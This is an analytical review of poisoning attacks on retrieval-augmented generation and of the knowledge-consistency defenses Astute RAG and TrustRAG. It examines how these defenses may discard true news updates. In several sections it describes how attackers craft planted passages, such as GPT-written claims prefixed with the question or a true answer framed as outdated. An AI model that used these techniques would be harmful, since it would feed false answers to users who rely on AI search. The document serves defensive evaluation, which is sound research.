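# How evaluations of poisoning-resistant retrieval-augmented generation measure, and miss, the cost to clean accuracy

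## Poisoned documents, model memory and the meaning of clean accuracy

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads documents from an outside collection before it answers a question. Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. Anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the answers. Since 2024, researchers have published a series of attacks that exploit this weakness, and a series of defenses. Some of the defenses compare each document with the answer the model would have given without the documents, and drop or overrule those that disagree. This stops many planted falsehoods, but it can also throw out a true document that reports something new, and the published accuracy figures may not show how often that happens.

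### Why models read documents at all

When a model whose training data ends in December 2016 is asked "Who is the President of Peru?" without retrieved documents, it answers Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, who held the office then. Kuczynski resigned in March 2018, and Martín Vizcarra took over.

In a RAG system, a retriever, which is a smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers, first compares the question with each passage in the collection and returns the most similar few, commonly five. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. If the collection holds news from 2018, the passages name Vizcarra, and the model can answer correctly even though its weights have not changed. The answer it would have given from its weights alone is its prior, which papers also call parametric or internal knowledge.

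Part of RAG's original purpose was to keep facts current. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked one model who held each post, using a Wikipedia snapshot from each date. With the matching snapshot, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. It named only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 snapshot and 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 snapshot, so replacing the snapshot was enough to update many of its answers.

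Newer models can answer far more questions from memory, but that memory still has large gaps. In the tests in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly without any document, Claude 52% and Gemini 46%. Accuracy was lower in law, where *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that the model's own answers to a set of questions about housing statutes were wrong 60% of the time. Memory is also of little use for questions about private documents and recent events.

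### Corpus poisoning

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack that prompted most of the defenses. In this attack, a form of corpus poisoning, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants passages in the collection so that the system gives that answer. The attacker needs no access to the language model and cannot read the rest of the collection. If the collection is built from Wikipedia, the attacker could plant the passages by editing some pages.

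A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must return it, and the language model must give the wrong answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues met these conditions separately. To produce the wrong answer, they had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting it, and try again until a model reading only that text gave the answer they wanted, which took around two attempts. To get the passage retrieved, they put the question itself in front of the text, so that the passage would closely resemble the question. In their running example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer is "Tim Cook". GPT-4's passage announces a surprising change of leadership in 2024, with Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

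The attacker added five such passages per question to a collection of 2.7 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people had typed into Google. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, two other standard question sets.

Later attacks need only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which, as *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes it, labels the true answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. This framing matters a good deal on recent models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five single-passage attacks on eight models, using only questions that the unpoisoned system had answered correctly. On GPT-5.5, a version of CorruptRAG was the strongest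 of the five, at 76%, 91% and 69% on the same three question sets. A single PoisonedRAG passage, which only asserts the wrong answer, reached 46%, 46% and 30%.

### What a defense can compare a document with

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, classify the defenses by the stage at which they act and the signal they use. Here it is enough to ask what a defense compares a document with.

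Some defenses try to detect poisoned passages from the statistics of their text, usually perplexity, which measures how improbable the wording is under a small language model. This works on the gibberish that some optimized attacks produce, but poorly on fluent text from a good model. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter missed all the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defenses and found that methods which try to detect poisoned entries had a negligible effect on most attacks.

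Other defenses compare the retrieved documents with one another. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then aggregates the answers. Another method builds a graph of contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set without a contradiction. These schemes depend on legitimate passages outnumbering planted ones. They can also have trouble with news, since the first report of a change may be retrieved with four older pages that contradict it.

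A defense can also judge a document by its source, using a record of where the document came from or how reliable its publisher has been. This works only if such a record exists, and a trusted source can still publish something false.

The remaining option is to compare the document with the model's prior. *ASTUTE RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) and *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) both have the model generate information about the question from memory, then reconcile it with the retrieved passages. TrustRAG first uses clustering to remove suspiciously similar passages. An attacker who can edit the collection cannot edit the model's weights, so the prior is the only source of evidence that corpus poisoning does not affect. The rest of the discussion covers defenses built on this comparison, called knowledge-consistency defenses.

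### How the papers keep score

Papers mainly report two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy, also called benign accuracy, is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has poisoned the collection. ASR is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Papers also report accuracy under attack, usually next to the ASR. This differs from clean accuracy, but tables often label both "ACC".

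Most papers count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. Zou and colleagues compared this rule with their own reading of the replies and found similar success rates. But the rule is crude, because it also counts replies that mention the attacker's answer only to reject it.

Accuracy under attack and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a system can also refuse or give a third answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG left 27% of the Natural Questions answers correct and turned 62% into the attacker's answer, so 11% were neither. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into four bins: correct, incorrect, both answers treated as plausible, and neither. It counts "both" towards accuracy and ASR, so the two figures can sum to more than 100%.

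A refusal, such as "I don't know", lowers the ASR just as a correct answer does, so a system can reach an ASR of zero by refusing every query. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and define the aim of a defense as minimizing ASR while keeping accuracy above a threshold θ, since a model that keeps rejecting queries is useless. Some attacks are also intended to make the system refuse, and Zhang and colleagues include a family of these.

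The constraint is sensible but limited, because θ applies to accuracy averaged over all test questions, and a knowledge-consistency defense does not affect all questions equally.

### Four cases

For any question the prior is right or wrong, and so is the retrieved document.

| Prior | Document | What the comparison finds | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement | Answer; either source will do |
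| Right | Wrong | Conflict | Keep the prior |
| Wrong | Right | Conflict | Follow the document |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement or conflict | Refuse, or look further |

Standard poisoning tests mostly cover the second row. The example of Peru in 2018, for a model trained in 2016, belongs in the third row. If a defense removes or overrules the truthful document in such a case, the result is a false rejection.

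Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, named the errors in the two middle rows. Context bias is the probability that a model answers wrongly when given a wrong document, if its prior (its answer without the document) was right. Prior bias is the probability that it answers wrongly when given a correct document, if its prior was wrong. Wu and colleagues tested six undefended models on 1,294 questions with both correct and altered documents. When only the prior was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both kept their prior about 4% of the time. Undefended models of that generation erred heavily towards the document, which explains why a defense that pulls the other way looks good on poisoned questions. Wu and colleagues also point out that a model can pass a test made up only of wrong documents by ignoring every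 document.

Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests for Astute RAG show roughly how common the third row is without an attack. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a mixed set of about 1,000 questions with passages from Google Search. The model's prior answer conflicted with the retrieved answer on 19.2% of the questions. In those conflicts, the prior was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved answer 52.6%. The model should therefore have kept its prior on about nine of every 100 questions and switched to the retrieved answer on about ten. Always keeping the prior would have lost slightly more correct answers than it saved. These figures cover one model and one search engine, and the balance will shift with both.

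The third row also covers two different situations. In one, the model has no answer of its own. If it responds that it doesn't know, the document has nothing to conflict with and the defense has no reason to reject it. In the other, the model has a definite answer that is out of date or was never right, and the defense may reject a true document that contradicts it. In an example from *Don't Pick a Winner*, a model was asked six times who advised the biologist Richard Dawkins and gave the same wrong answer, John Maynard Smith, every time, so checking its answers against each other would not have caught the error.

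### True updates and forged ones

*ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark of knowledge conflicts, lists misinformation and change over time as separate causes of conflict. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) reports much the same division from an earlier survey. Comparing a document with what the model would have answered without it can reveal a contradiction, but not which of these caused it.

One passage correctly reports that Kuczynski has resigned and Vizcarra is president of Peru. The other, a forgery from PoisonedRAG, reports that Tim Cook has left Apple and is chief executive of OpenAI. Both describe a recent change in who holds a post, and both contradict the prior of a model trained before the supposed date. Whether such a change happened depends on events after the training data ends, and the prior contains no information about those.

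A good model may notice that a forged document is less plausible than a genuine one. Wu and colleagues found that models are less likely to adopt a document's value the further it is from their own. But an attacker can make a forgery more plausible. The PURPOSE attack first queries a public language model for the established facts around a question, then invents an event that is consistent with those facts but changes the answer. For "Who is the CEO of Apple?" it invents a report that Cook has stepped down and names a successor. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade how much each planted passage conflicted with the established facts, from 0 for no conflict to 3 for a flat contradiction. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's passages averaged 2.70 and PURPOSE's averaged 1.15. Against Astute RAG, PURPOSE's average success rate was 14.7 points higher than that of the strongest earlier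 attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that future defenses should check whether a claimed update is traceable and temporally valid, which requires evidence from outside the model's prior.

Zhurekbay and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the attacker's side: a model's readiness to defer to a coherent document lets it use fresh facts, but also lets a poisoned passage override a correct prior. A defense that reduces this deference across the board will also reduce it for true updates. The size of that reduction is an empirical question, and clean accuracy should reflect it.

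Whether clean accuracy reveals the cost of a defense depends on the test questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, nobody has poisoned the collection, and plain RAG, the same system with no defense, answers all 100 correctly. Now add a defense that always keeps the model's prior, its answer from memory, when a document contradicts it. If the prior was right on 97 questions, the defended system scores 97%. It has rejected every correct update in the test, but three losses and no gains are not significant on a standard test (p = 0.25). If the prior was wrong on 40 questions, meaning the model had a wrong answer rather than no answer, the same defense scores 60%, which is too low to deploy. Published clean-accuracy figures for these defenses can therefore reveal this cost only if they rest on enough questions where the prior is wrong and the document is right.

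## How Astute RAG and TrustRAG can discard a true document

Astute RAG and TrustRAG both add the model's own memory to the evidence before the model answers. If a document contradicts the rest of the evidence, Astute RAG keeps it until the last step and can only rank it below the alternatives, whereas TrustRAG can delete it earlier, which prevents it from affecting the answer.

### Astute RAG

Wang and colleagues designed Astute RAG for bad retrieval in general, of which poisoning is one kind. It works entirely through prompts, without training. It takes a question q, retrieved passages E = [e₁, …, eₙ], a language model M and three prompts, p_gen, p_con and p_ans. The setting m̂ is the maximum number of passages the model may write from memory, and t is the number of rounds of consolidation. Both are 1 by default.

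The model first writes down what it remembers:

I = M(p_gen, q, m̂)

I is a list of m passages that the model writes from memory, where m can be anything from zero to m̂. The model is prompted to give accurate and relevant information, and to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. With m̂ = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question. For about three questions in ten, then, there was no passage from memory for the retrieved documents to contradict.

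The method then joins the two sets of passages and labels each one by origin:

D₀ = E ⊕ I

S₀ = [1{d ∈ E} for d in D₀]

The label is 1 for a retrieved passage and 0 for one from the model's memory. It records nothing else, so a company's own announcement and a ten-year-old blog post get the same label. A passage has no date unless its text mentions one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each retrieved passage was only the paragraph that matched Google's search snippet, so a date at the top of the page would often have been missing.

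With t = 1, a single further call does the rest:

a = M(p_ans, q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩)

In this call the model merges passages that agree, puts conflicting ones into separate groups, and drops whatever is irrelevant. It proposes an answer for each group, with a confidence score, and then selects the "most accurate and well-supported" answer. If t is larger, the model does the grouping in separate calls first, and each round refines the groups from the round before:

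⟨D_{j+1}, S_{j+1}⟩ = M(p_con, q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩, ⟨D_j, S_j⟩)

The original passages D₀ are part of every call, so the model can still recover a detail that an earlier summary left out.

The model chooses between the groups without a formula. Wang and colleagues write that the comparison lets the model consider the source of the knowledge, confirmation across sources, frequency and thoroughness. The prompt itself is shorter, and bases the confidence score on the credibility and agreement of the information. Agreement is a poor guide when a fact has changed recently, because outdated pages agree with the model's outdated knowledge. None of the three prompts mentions dates, or the possibility that a retrieved passage is newer than the model's own knowledge.

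Wang and colleagues also used a language model to judge the intermediate steps. It rated 98.2% of the groupings and 95.0% of the confidence scores correct. But for the confidence scores, the judge was told to check only whether the confidence fit the support in the grouped passages, and that a correct score does not imply a correct answer. High confidence in an outdated name would pass this check if enough old pages supported it.

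### TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues put a filter, Clean Retrieval, before a similar procedure. The filter looks for the close similarity between passages that one language model wrote for the same attack, as in PoisonedRAG. It does not use the model's memory.

The embedding model SimCSE turns each retrieved document into a list of numbers, or vector. K-means clustering then divides the vectors into k groups, assigning each to the group whose average is nearest. Zhou and colleagues set k = 2. They argue that planted documents form one tight cluster while genuine ones are more spread out, and that a larger k would only split the genuine documents into artificial groups.

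K-means with k = 2 splits the retrieved documents into two groups even when none are poisoned. Used alone, it therefore tends to discard good documents, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and it kept only 53% of them on unpoisoned Natural Questions retrievals. To reduce this, they added a check that uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the documents in a group share little wording, the filter keeps the group.

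The filter uses a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.85 on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues tried values 0.05 higher and lower for each, and report that neither the detection score nor the share of clean documents kept changed by more than 1.8%. The 2026 workshop version of the paper gives both thresholds but not the exact rule that combines them, so any prediction of what the filter will remove is rough.

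The second stage, Conflict Resolution, calls the model three times. The first call has it write one passage from memory, in under 50 words and at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the wording. Zhou and colleagues didn't have the model write several varied passages because their early experiments suggested that this could lead to hallucinations. As in Astute RAG, the model can state that it doesn't know.

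In the second call, the model consolidates its memory passage and the remaining documents into one text. The third call gives the model this text as "external information", along with the memory passage, and asks for a final answer. The third call doesn't include the original documents, so the model can't use anything it dropped during consolidation. In the workshop version, the model must base its answer on one of the two sources, "but not both".

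The TrustRAG prompts that Zhou and colleagues publish treat conflicting documents much more harshly than Astute RAG's prompts do. Astute RAG has the model put conflicting documents in separate groups, whereas TrustRAG has it "exclude irrelevant or conflicting documents" and give priority to the most consistent and best supported information. Under TrustRAG, the model must also exclude documents that contain a specific answer without context or that look like instructions. The final prompt includes a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy, but none that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. None of TrustRAG's prompts mentions dates or newer information.

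This preference for agreement is deliberate. Zhou and colleagues write that internal knowledge helps the model "select documents that align with its internal understanding", and they credit this with improving resistance to attacks.

The memory passage enters the second stage twice, first during consolidation and again in the final call. One of Zhou and colleagues' case studies shows how this can go wrong. The question is how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* has. The first stage removes two planted passages that give the wrong number, five. Three genuine documents remain, but none answers the question, and one is about pepper spray. The model's memory passage gives the correct number, four. During consolidation, the model excludes all three documents and reproduces the memory passage word for word. In the final call, the model receives this text as external information and treats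 the text's consistency with its own knowledge as further evidence that the text is reliable.

The answer is right, but these steps only compared the model's memory with a copy of itself. If the model had remembered the wrong number, they would have appeared to confirm it.

### A new chief executive

Suppose that a company called Northfield replaced its chief executive, Ruth Adler, with Daniel Vega after the model's training data ended. A user asks who runs Northfield. The retriever returns ten documents, and nobody has planted any of them. One, three or eight of the ten report that Vega has taken over, and the rest are older pages that name Adler. The model remembers Adler. (TrustRAG's experiments mostly used five documents per question, though Zhou and colleagues also tried up to 20.)

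| Step | How the news about Vega can be lost | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Both: writing from memory | The model writes a passage naming Adler, which adds support for the old answer | The model can write nothing if it is unsure |
| Astute RAG: grouping | The model treats a report as irrelevant, perhaps because it never mentions Vega's job title | Conflicting passages get a group of their own |
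| Astute RAG: choosing a group | Adler's group has the memory and the older pages behind it | Vega's group may be larger, or may give a date |
| TrustRAG: clustering | Similar reports look like a batch of planted text | The ROUGE-L check spares groups with varied wording |
| TrustRAG: consolidation | The model excludes the reports as conflicting, or excludes a short news alert as an answer without context | If most documents name Vega, those naming Adler are the conflicting ones |
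| TrustRAG: final answer | The model distrusts the external text and answers from memory | The model may judge the external text more reliable |

With one report, Astute RAG puts one document in a group for Vega and nine documents, plus the model's memory, in a group for Adler. Frequency and confirmation across sources both favor Adler. The report is most likely to be kept if it gives the date of the appointment, because a capable model may then work out that the two groups describe different periods, even though the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

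TrustRAG's first stage will probably keep a lone true report, because the filter looks for groups of similar documents. The second stage is more likely to discard it. Zhou and colleagues rely on that stage to catch a single planted document that the clustering has let through, and a single true report of a change looks much the same, because it also contradicts both the model's memory and the older pages.

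In another of their case studies, similar to the Northfield example, the question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. A planted passage states that the Sharks have, surprisingly, started playing at Levi's Stadium, while one genuine document and the model's memory both give the SAP Center. The model excludes the planted passage because it judges that Levi's Stadium is not the correct home stadium. It is right, but its reason amounts to the passage disagreeing with the other evidence, and a first report of a real move would also have disagreed with that evidence.

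With three reports naming Vega, the documents in Astute RAG's Vega group support one another, but seven older pages and the model's memory still support Adler. In TrustRAG, the three reports could be discarded because of clustering. Zhou and colleagues plotted the documents for a sample question and found that planted ones tended to form a distinct cluster once there were more than two. Three reports that copy the same press release could also form a cluster, which TrustRAG might then remove.

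With eight reports, Astute RAG should usually answer Vega. Wang and colleagues give an example with a similar balance of evidence. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote from memory that Zachary Levi plays him in all the films. Of the ten retrieved passages, four named Jason Lee, one supported Levi and five were irrelevant. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, wrote that its memory conflicted with external sources, and answered Lee.

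Astute RAG can therefore overrule a definite but wrong memory when retrieved documents contradict it. But this example is fairly easy, because the retrieved passages favored Lee by four to one, the same ratio as eight reports to two older pages. It is also a single case that Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration, and it gives little reason to expect that one report would prevail against nine older pages.

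Their other example suggests that a remembered answer needs little outside support. The question was who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. The model's remembered answer was Jack Nicholson, one retrieved passage agreed, and the model's confidence was 100%. The answer was correct, and no passage named another winner. In all three versions of the Northfield example, though, Adler's group would also have both the model's memory and an agreeing document.

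TrustRAG's result with eight reports depends on how similar they are. If eight journalists wrote them independently, most should get through the first stage. Vega is then the consistent and well-supported answer, which the consolidation prompt favors. But if the eight are versions of one news agency story, K-means can easily separate them from the two older pages, and the filter may well remove them. Adler is then the answer in both the remaining pages and the model's memory, so wider coverage of the change makes the correct answer less likely.

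### Losses from the prior and losses from clustering

Clustering would remove the eight reports whatever answer the model had memorized, but that answer would determine whether the removal did any harm. If the model had memorized Vega, it could still answer correctly despite the false rejections. If it had memorized Adler, it would have no evidence left for the right answer.

True reports need not be copies of one another to exceed the ROUGE-L threshold. Consider two invented sentences:

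- Northfield has named Daniel Vega as its new chief executive, replacing Ruth Adler, who led the company for nine years.
- Ruth Adler is stepping down after nine years at Northfield, and Daniel Vega will take over as chief executive in March.

The longest sequence of words they share in order is "Northfield Daniel Vega as chief executive", which is six words. The sentences have 20 and 21 words, so the usual form of ROUGE-L gives 2 × 6 / (20 + 21) = 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.25. Almost all of the shared words are names or part of a job title, which any report of the appointment would need. A threshold of 0.25 is therefore low for texts about the same event, although longer reports would score differently, and their embeddings might not be similar enough for the filter to remove them.

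Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how strongly the filter depends on similarity. In one test on HotpotQA, they planted five passages per question, as many as the retriever returns. Passages from PoisonedRAG's standard method took all five places, and the filter removed every one. When Zhou and colleagues varied the prompts to produce more diverse passages, planted text made up 88% of what the retriever returned, and the filter reduced that share only to 50%. They treat diverse passages as a harder attack, which the second stage must handle. The same result means that the filter is more likely to discard true reports that copy one another than true reports that are worded differently. The filter can also remove every retrieved document. If all ten Northfield documents repeated the same press release, the model might have to answer from memory alone.

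The filter assumes that genuine documents are more spread out than planted ones, which is more reasonable for some collections than others. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, which probably has few near-identical passages about one event, while a news archive would have many, especially in the days after a change.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025), a later defense, criticizes existing methods for filtering so aggressively that they lose valuable information. Its first stage therefore combines clustering with a check on how relevant each document's entities and relations are to the question. This could save some of the eight reports, since they are relevant. But the second stage filters out contradictions involving internal and external knowledge, so a report that passes the first stage could still be rejected for contradicting the model's outdated knowledge.

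Some losses in the later steps also have causes other than the prior. With nine older pages against one report, a model that had never heard of Northfield would also tend to answer Adler, and so might plain RAG. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, note that a model reading all the documents together can miss a valid answer that only one of them supports. They describe Astute RAG as using clustering and the model's memory to filter out outliers, and argue that a system should handle different kinds of conflict differently, for instance by presenting several answers to an ambiguous question but suppressing misinformation. When a fact changes over time, the system needs another rule that prefers the later of two statements that were each true when written. Neither Astute RAG nor TrustRAG has such a rule in its prompts.

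Isolating the effect of the prior would require replacing the nine older pages with irrelevant ones and keeping one document that reports Vega's appointment. The model's memory would then be the only evidence for Adler. If the defended system answered Adler while plain RAG answered Vega, the prior would be the likely cause.

Zhou and colleagues' ablation study of TrustRAG includes a version without K-means and a version without internal knowledge. Running both on the Northfield question should show why the true document was discarded, because each cause should produce a different pattern of answers. With eight copies of one story and two older pages, removing K-means should restore the answer Vega, but removing internal knowledge should not, because the two older pages still name Adler. With one report and nine irrelevant documents, removing internal knowledge should restore Vega, and removing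 K-means should make little difference. With one report and nine older pages, removing either component may not be enough, because the older pages outnumber the report.

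## What the published clean-accuracy tables can show

Neither the Astute RAG paper nor the TrustRAG paper reports separate results, in the main text or the appendices, for update questions or for questions where the model's prior was wrong and the documents were right. Both papers do report no-retrieval accuracy alongside clean accuracy, and these two figures give a lower bound on a defense's accuracy on the questions that memory got wrong. For TrustRAG, this bound is often low. The bound for Astute RAG is more informative because Wang and colleagues also scored the questions on which memory and retrieval gave conflicting results.

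### TrustRAG's 300 questions

Zhou and colleagues measured clean accuracy on Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with three models. They mention the number of questions, 100 per set, only in a comparison of running times, but every clean accuracy they report for these sets is a whole percentage, which is consistent with that number.

TrustRAG's test questions are probably the ones that PoisonedRAG targeted. TrustRAG's experiments use the PoisonedRAG attack, which was originally tested on 100 target questions from each of the same three datasets. Plain RAG's accuracy is also similar in both papers. PoisonedRAG reports 70% on NQ, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO with PaLM 2, while TrustRAG reports 76%, 82% and 81% with GPT-4o.

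Zou and colleagues chose their target questions at random, ten at a time, from those with a specific factual answer. They don't mention checking whether a model already knew the answers. Their NQ examples include who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible* and which mineral is the most stable at the Earth's surface. These facts don't change, and a model could easily have learned them in training.

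This is a reasonable way to test an attack, which needs a clear right answer to overturn, but a weaker way to test how much a defense lowers clean accuracy. GPT-4o answered 76% of the NQ questions correctly both with and without documents, and on MS-MARCO it answered 81% correctly with them and 80% without. Documents made a large difference only on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o scored 82% there with documents and 64% without.

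### The worst case where memory is wrong

Let p be no-retrieval accuracy, the share of questions on which the prior is right, and let A be the defended system's clean accuracy. Write a_R for its accuracy on the questions where the prior is right, and a_W for its accuracy where the prior is wrong. Then

A = p·a_R + (1 − p)·a_W

The tables give A and p but neither a_R nor a_W. Since a_R can't be more than 1,

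a_W ≥ max(0, (A − p) / (1 − p))

Take GPT-4o on NQ. Its prior was right on 76 of the 100 questions and wrong on 24, and TrustRAG answered 84 correctly. Even if those 84 include all 76 that the model knew, the other eight must come from the 24 it didn't know. TrustRAG therefore answered at least a third of the 24 correctly. The same calculation for all nine of Zhou and colleagues' clean tests gives:

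| Model and question set | No retrieval | Plain RAG | TrustRAG | Fewest correct answers where the prior was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, NQ | 76% | 76% | 84% | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 84% | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 80% | 81% | 89% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 70% | 71% | 82% | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 74% | 36 of 62 (58%) |
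| Llama 3.1 8B, MS-MARCO | 75% | 79% | 85% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Mistral-Nemo, NQ | 70% | 69% | 69% | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Mistral-Nemo, HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 78% | 21 of 43 (49%) |
| Mistral-Nemo, MS-MARCO | 70% | 82% | 82% | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The last column gives lower bounds, not measured failure rates, and the true figures are probably higher. TrustRAG's 84 correct answers on NQ could include all 24 of the questions GPT-4o didn't know, which would mean it got 16 of the other 76 wrong. If it instead answered 95% of those 76 correctly, which seems more realistic, its accuracy on the 24 was about 49%.

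A wrong answer among the 24 is not necessarily a false rejection either. The retriever may have returned nothing useful, or plain RAG may also have answered incorrectly from the same documents.

The most striking entry is the zero for Mistral-Nemo on NQ, where answering from memory alone would have scored 70%, one point more than TrustRAG did. The table is therefore consistent with TrustRAG rejecting every document that contradicted Mistral-Nemo's memory. TrustRAG probably doesn't do this in general. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B knew only 38% of the answers but reached 74% with TrustRAG, so it must have used the documents often.

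HotpotQA is also the only one of the three sets where the scores guarantee a good number of relevant cases for every model. If plain RAG scores V, documents must have corrected the prior on at least V − p of the questions. On HotpotQA, that minimum is 18 questions with GPT-4o, 21 with Mistral-Nemo and 33 with Llama. On NQ with GPT-4o, the minimum is zero. Documents probably corrected GPT-4o on some NQ questions and misled it on equally many others, but the published averages don't show how many.

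### How much 100 questions can settle

A score of 84% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. If Zhou and colleagues had reported accuracy on the 24 NQ questions that GPT-4o didn't know, the margin for a score of 50% would have been about 20 points.

The bound follows by arithmetic for the questions in the test, but small changes in the inputs change it a lot. Another table in Zhou and colleagues' preprint gives TrustRAG's clean accuracy with GPT-4o on NQ as 81% instead of 84%, which lowers the bound from 33% to 21%. The effect of model size is also hard to determine. TrustRAG scored 82% on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B and 76% with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

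The tables also don't show whether TrustRAG got questions wrong that plain RAG had answered correctly. On NQ with GPT-4o, TrustRAG got 16 questions wrong, and plain RAG may have answered all of them correctly, or none. The eight-point improvement could therefore reflect anything from eight gains and no losses to 24 gains and 16 losses. In a standard paired test, the first would be strong evidence of an improvement (p = 0.008) and the second weak evidence (p = 0.27). Determining where the result falls in this range would require both systems' answers to the individual questions.

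### Memory can cover for a discarded document

Zhou and colleagues also ran TrustRAG on Llama 3.1 8B without the passage that the model writes from memory. On unpoisoned collections, accuracy fell from 82% to 64% on NQ, from 74% to 67% on HotpotQA and from 85% to 75% on MS-MARCO. They treat this as evidence that internal knowledge helps, and on these questions it clearly does.

But the reduced version also did worse than plain RAG on all three sets, by seven points on NQ and by four on each of the others. Each gap is small for 100 questions, though all three are in the same direction. This is probably because the rest of TrustRAG discards some useful documents. With the settings Zhou and colleagues recommend, the clustering filter removed 15% of the genuine documents on NQ, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO when the collection held no planted text. In the full system, the model's memory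 then supplied many of the missing answers, and the system scored higher than plain RAG.

That only works if the model's memory is right, which it wasn't in the Northfield example. So clean accuracy on questions the model can mostly answer from memory will understate how many useful documents TrustRAG discards.

Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on NQ with up to 20 retrieved documents and concluded that it doesn't degrade performance even "in entirely clean scenarios". That is a fair conclusion about average accuracy on those questions, but it doesn't apply to questions where the model's memory is out of date.

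### Astute RAG's conflicts

Wang and colleagues' test is larger and harder. It has 1,042 short-answer questions from NQ, TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and PopQA (obscure facts). They paired each question with passages from the first ten pages they could open among the top 30 Google results. They didn't choose questions according to what the search returned, so bad retrieval is about as common in the test as in practice.

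They don't state how many questions came from each set, but the published percentages fit 295, 283, 286 and 178. With those counts, the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are:

| Question set | Questions | Prior wrong | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | Lowest possible accuracy where the prior was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 295 | 156 | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 283 | 51 | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% | 12% |
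| BioASQ | 286 | 142 | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% | 20% |
| PopQA | 178 | 125 | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% | 21% |
| All | 1,042 | 474 | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% | 16% |

Claude's prior was wrong on 474 questions, compared with 20 to 36 in each of TrustRAG's tests with GPT-4o. Yet the bounds are lower than most of TrustRAG's, mainly because many of these questions are hard with or without documents. On PopQA, for instance, plain RAG got only 36% right, so a low score where the prior was wrong is weak evidence that Astute RAG rejected anything.

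Wang and colleagues also report accuracy on conflicts, which they define as questions where either the model's answer from memory or plain RAG's answer is correct, but not both. Conflicts made up 19.2% of the questions, or about 200. Plain RAG's answer was correct on 52.6% of them, or about 105, and the answer from memory was correct on the other 95 or so.

Astute RAG chose the correct answer in approximately 80% of the conflicts, or about 160. Suppose that it got every one of the 95 right where memory was correct. The remaining 65 correct answers must then come from the 105 where the documents were correct:

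(0.80 − 0.474) / 0.526 ≈ 0.62

So Astute RAG took the right answer from the documents in at least about 62% of the cases where the documents were right and memory was wrong. This figure is much more informative than the 16% in the table, because it covers only questions that plain RAG answered correctly.

It also limits how many answers Astute RAG could have lost within the conflicts. Plain RAG got all 105 right by definition, so Astute RAG lost at most about 40 of them. It recovered between 55 and 95 of the answers that plain RAG had got wrong. If its accuracy was 80% in both directions, it lost 21 answers and recovered 76, a large net gain of 55. On a set made up entirely of questions where memory is out of date, however, there would be no such answers to recover, so Astute RAG could only lose answers.

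The 62% is approximate because Wang and colleagues round the 80% it depends on, and each point of error in the 80% moves the bound by about two points. The 105 questions also include an unknown number on which Claude had no answer of its own. If there were 30 of these, and Astute RAG followed the documents on all of them, the bound would drop to 47% for the other 75, which are closer to the case of an outdated memory.

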